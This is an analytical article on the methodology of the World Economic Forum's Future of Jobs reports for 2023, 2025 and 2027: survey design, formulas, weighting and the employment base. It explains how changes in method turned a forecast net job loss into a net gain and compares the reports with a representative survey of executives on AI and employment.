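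## The 2023 and 2025 editions: estimates for each role

In 2023 the World Economic Forum began calculating a separate rate of change for each role and multiplying it by an official count of the people in that role. It estimated a net loss of 14 million jobs for 2023–2027 in the 2023 edition and a net gain of 78 million for 2025–2030 in the 2025 edition. Between the two editions, the Forum changed the question it asked companies, its formula and its base workforce. These changes alone could have turned a loss into a gain.

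Estimating a rate for a single role requires responses from many companies, because each company names only a few roles. For the 2025 edition, more than two dozen survey partners and a dozen other organisations helped the World Economic Forum reach companies. The Forum did not publish how many companies they approached, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

### What companies were asked

In both editions, executives sorted roles into groups by outlook and estimated how much of their workforce each group made up. The groups differed.

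| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of roles | 6 | 4 |
| Roles allowed per group | 3 | 5 |
| Places for growing roles | 6 | 10 |
| Places for declining roles | 6 | 5 |
| Places for stable roles | 6 | 5 |
| What companies estimated | Each group's share of the workforce now and in 2027 | Each group's share now, and its expected growth or decline |

On the 2023 form, executives could name growing, stable or declining roles, both large and small specialised ones. In 2025 the Forum kept all three groups for large roles, but executives could name small roles only if they were strategically important and growing. A company that planned to phase out a small specialist team had no obvious place to record it. Executives didn't have to fill every place, but the 2025 form had twice as many places for growing roles as for declining ones.

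The other change concerns growth in a company's total workforce. Suppose a company has 200 clerks among 1,000 employees and expects to have 150 among 1,200, a 25% cut in clerks. In the 2023 survey, it would have reported a fall in their share from 20% to 12.5%, which the Forum would have read as a 37.5% decline. If it also expects its developers to increase from 200 to 350, their number grows by 75%, but their share grows by only 46%. The 2023 question therefore overstates every decline and understates every gain for an expanding company. The 2025 question appears to ask for the growth or decline directly, which removes this bias.

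### The formula for a role

The World Economic Forum described the 2023 calculation fairly clearly:

net growth = sum of the changes in workforce share ÷ sum of the current workforce shares

The sums include every company that named the role. Companies that called it stable add nothing to the numerator, but the share of their staff in the role still counts in the denominator, which brings the result closer to zero. In an invented example, one company expects a role to grow from 10% to 12% of its staff, another expects it to fall from 20% to 15%, and a third has 30% of its staff in the role and calls it stable. Net growth is (2 − 5) ÷ 60, or −5%. Churn is (2 + 5) ÷ 60, or about 12%.

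The 2025 description is harder to follow. According to the World Economic Forum, the calculation starts with a simple mean of the growth and decline that companies expect for the role, and then takes a weighted average. The most natural reconstruction is:

net growth = (W₁ × G − W₂ × D) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + W₃)

G is the average growth expected by companies that list the role as growing, and D is the average decline expected by those that list it as declining. W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weights of the growing, declining and stable answers. The appendix leaves several points open:

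- In one clause the weights are numbers of respondents, and in the next they are workforce shares.
- The clause on respondents mentions those who consider the role "growing and stable" and omits those who consider it declining, which is probably a slip.
- Companies gave one workforce share for a group of up to five roles, and the Forum does not explain how it divided that share among them.
- Companies also seem to have given one growth rate for the whole group, so a bank that listed both software developers and security guards as growing would have reported the same rate for both.

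The choice of weights can determine whether a role appears to grow or shrink. For example, ten companies might name the same role, with six expecting it to grow by 20%, two expecting it to shrink by 30%, and two expecting it to remain stable. If each company counts equally, net growth is (6 × 20% − 2 × 30%) ÷ 10, or +6%. If companies are instead weighted by the role's share of their workforce, and that share is 10% at each growing company, 40% at each shrinking one and 20% at each stable one, net growth is (60 × 20% − 80 × 30%) ÷ 180, or about −7%.

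### A firm of 500 counts as much as one of 500,000

Neither kind of weight accounts for a company's size. In another invented example, customer service workers make up 10% of staff at each of two companies. The first has 500 employees and expects to increase its 50 customer service workers by 40%, to 70. The second has 500,000 employees and expects to cut its 50,000 customer service workers by 10%, to 45,000. The simple average of the two rates is 15% growth. Together, the companies would employ 4,980 fewer customer service workers, a decline of about 10%. If official statistics count 10 million such workers, the simple average gives 1.5 million new jobs, while the combined rate gives about 1 million lost jobs.

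Weighting companies by their number of staff would let a handful of giant companies determine the result for many roles. A common solution is to weight each size class of firms by its share of total employment. The Forum's appendix does not describe any such adjustment.

### From 2.76 billion employees to 1.18 billion

The ILO employment counts behind the job totals more than doubled between the two editions.

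| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the ILO data | 820 million | 2.18 billion |
| After adding China | China not added | 2.76 billion |
| Base workforce (roles with enough answers) | 673 million | 1.18 billion |
| Created jobs | 69 million (10%) | 170 million (14%) |
| Displaced jobs | 83 million (12%) | 92 million (8%) |
| Net growth | −14 million (−2%) | +78 million (+7%) |
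| Churn | 23% | 22% |

The percentages are shares of the base workforce, and the published totals in both editions are consistent with this. However, the Forum described the net gain of 78 million jobs as 7% of "total employment" in its key findings for 2025. The base covers only 43% of the 2.76 billion employees, compared with 82% of the smaller ILO total in 2023. The other 1.58 billion work in roles that too few companies named. A 5% fall in employment in those roles would cancel the whole net gain. The Forum did warn readers in the chapter on jobs not to treat its conclusions as comprehensive.

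The ILO data do not break down Chinese employment by occupation. In 2023 the Forum left China, India and Indonesia out of the job totals and wrote that going beyond the 673 million employees it covered would require "unfounded assumptions regarding the structure of labour markets". In 2025 it made such an assumption for China, using the country's share of world employment to scale up the ILO counts as if Chinese workers had the same mix of occupations as the rest of the world. The totals imply a multiplier of about 1.27. If the Forum applied it equally to every role, the adjustment raised the net gain from about 62 million to 78 million jobs but left the percentages unchanged. If China has relatively more factory workers and fewer shop assistants than other countries, the estimated mix of occupations is wrong.

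**Who counts as an employee.** The Forum says it used data on employees because the companies in its survey employ people formally. Its 2023 edition put the number of employees worldwide at 1.74 billion, but its 2025 edition counted 2.18 billion without China. Employment cannot have grown that fast, so the definition probably changed. The newer figure may include self-employed people, which would help explain why the 2025 base contains more than 200 million farmworkers.

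The Forum used ILO counts that sort workers into about 40 broad categories, but the 2025 edition has rates for more than 120 roles. Software developers and database specialists, for example, fall into the same category. In 2023 the Forum divided the workers in such categories among roles according to how often companies had selected each role. This would overestimate the number of workers in a role that many companies select but few people hold. The Forum does not explain in the 2025 appendix how it divided the categories for that edition.

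### Why a net loss became a net gain

A larger base cannot turn a net loss into a gain if every role grows in proportion. The 2023 rate of −2%, applied to 1.18 billion employees, would give a net loss of about 25 million. But the mix of roles changed too. Suppose employers expect clerical jobs to shrink by 20% and all other jobs to grow by 10%. The net result is −2% if clerks make up 40% of the base and +4% if they make up 20%, even though employers' expectations are the same.

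A change in the countries covered probably affected the net total between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 the World Economic Forum expected a net loss of 14 million jobs. That included a loss of 26 million in record-keeping and administrative roles, without which the total would have been a gain of 12 million. In 2025 it named only China as missing from the ILO data, so it had apparently added India and Indonesia, where far more people work on farms than in offices. Farmworkers account for 35 million of the 78 million net new jobs in the 2025 forecast. Without them there would still be a gain of 43 million, or about 4% of the remaining base.

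The farmworker figure also rests on weak evidence. The Forum applied the plans of companies with at least 500 employees to more than 200 million people, many of them on small farms. It named climate adaptation and efforts to cut carbon emissions as the main reasons for the growth, but these trends were also the largest drivers of decline in farm work.

The new question probably affected the totals as well. The Forum seems to have included general employment growth, taken from ILO projections, in the 2018 and 2020 totals. In 2023 it multiplied its rates by current employment only, and its question about shares could not pick up growth in the companies themselves. In 2025 executives could report that growth directly. The net total was negative in 2023 and positive in the other three editions, which is the pattern these changes would produce even if employers' expectations had stayed the same.

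Expectations for the weakest roles hardly changed. In both 2023 and 2025, companies expected bank tellers, postal clerks, cashiers and data entry clerks to decline fastest. To show how much the outlook for other roles had improved, the Forum would have to apply the rates from both editions to the same roles and headcounts. Even then, the comparison would be inexact because the survey question changed.

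The 2025 edition also divides the job totals among causes, such as ageing populations and robots. The Forum attributed all 170 million created and 92 million displaced jobs to such trends. That is a net gain of 78 million jobs, but the net effects in its chart of 21 trends add up to only about 42 million, and the rest has no stated cause. AI and information processing account for 11 million created and 9 million displaced jobs.

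### What the partner data add

Data from other companies fill several boxes in the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), next to the survey results:

- **LinkedIn** compared hiring rates from January 2021 to July 2024 and found that members with skills for environmental work got hired at a higher rate than members overall.
- **Indeed** had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate its own ability to replace people in more than 2,800 skills. The model rated 69% of them low or very low and none very high.
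- **ADP** ranked employees' reasons for staying in a job, with working hours first. It also used American payroll data to compare wages across five levels of job preparation, and found that the median wage rises by 37% per level on average.

Coursera was the fourth partner in 2025. The 2023 partners were the same, but without ADP. The Forum did not name Lightcast, a company that analyses job advertisements, as a partner for either edition.

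None of these data enter the formula for the job totals, which uses only survey answers and ILO counts. The partners influence the totals indirectly, because the Forum added emerging roles from its work with them to the list that executives choose from. A role can count toward the totals only if it is on that list or in a free-text answer that the Forum can match to the list.

Indeed's exercise used GPT-4o's ratings of itself, so it does not measure how many people the model has replaced. It is also out of date, because the models of late 2026 can do far more than GPT-4o.

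### A survey with representative samples

Economists at several central banks and universities have asked executives similar questions using a different survey design. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It used standing panels designed to match each country's firms by characteristics such as industry and region. In the American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone and confirm their position, and the executives are not paid to take part.

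Over ten years, employment in the American and British panels has moved in line with national figures. The researchers also compared executives' forecasts for their own firms with what happened a year later and found a close match. The Forum has published no comparable test of its respondents' forecasts.

More than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. British firms expected a cut of 1.4% and American firms 1.2%.

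The Forum's net gain of 7% covers all causes of change over five years, so these figures don't contradict it. The closest comparison is with the Forum's estimate for AI and information processing, a net gain of about 0.2% of its base workforce. The two surveys therefore differ even on whether AI increases or reduces the number of jobs, though they also differ in countries, period and date.

Yotzov and colleagues found that larger British firms expected AI to cut employment more than smaller ones did, even after allowing for industry and other characteristics. The Forum assumes no such difference when it extrapolates from large employers.

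The economists' survey also has limits. Executives chose among five bands, and the researchers assigned a number to each, such as −7.5% for any cut of more than 5%. The one-year forecasts proved accurate, but three-year forecasts about a new technology may not be. Like the Forum's survey, the economists' survey leaves out jobs at firms that do not exist yet.

### The 2027 edition

The 2025 edition uses survey answers collected from May to September 2024. The World Economic Forum published newer answers on 3 December 2026 in the sixth edition, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026). It covers 2027–2032 and draws on more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers, in 28 industries and 55 economies. The Forum now expects a net gain of 89 million jobs. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) breaks this down into 217 million jobs created and 128 million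 displaced.

Displaced jobs have risen from 92 million to 128 million, but the employment base seems to have grown again. According to CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), a Chinese news report, the net gain equals about 6% of the employment covered, which implies a base of roughly 1.5 billion. Applied to that base, the 2025 rates would give about 117 million displaced jobs and 216 million created jobs, so most of the increase in both totals may come from counting more workers.

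The figures for AI have risen faster than the base. According to the same news report, AI is expected to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million, double the displacement figure in the 2025 edition. The expected gain in farmworkers has fallen from 35 million to 12 million.
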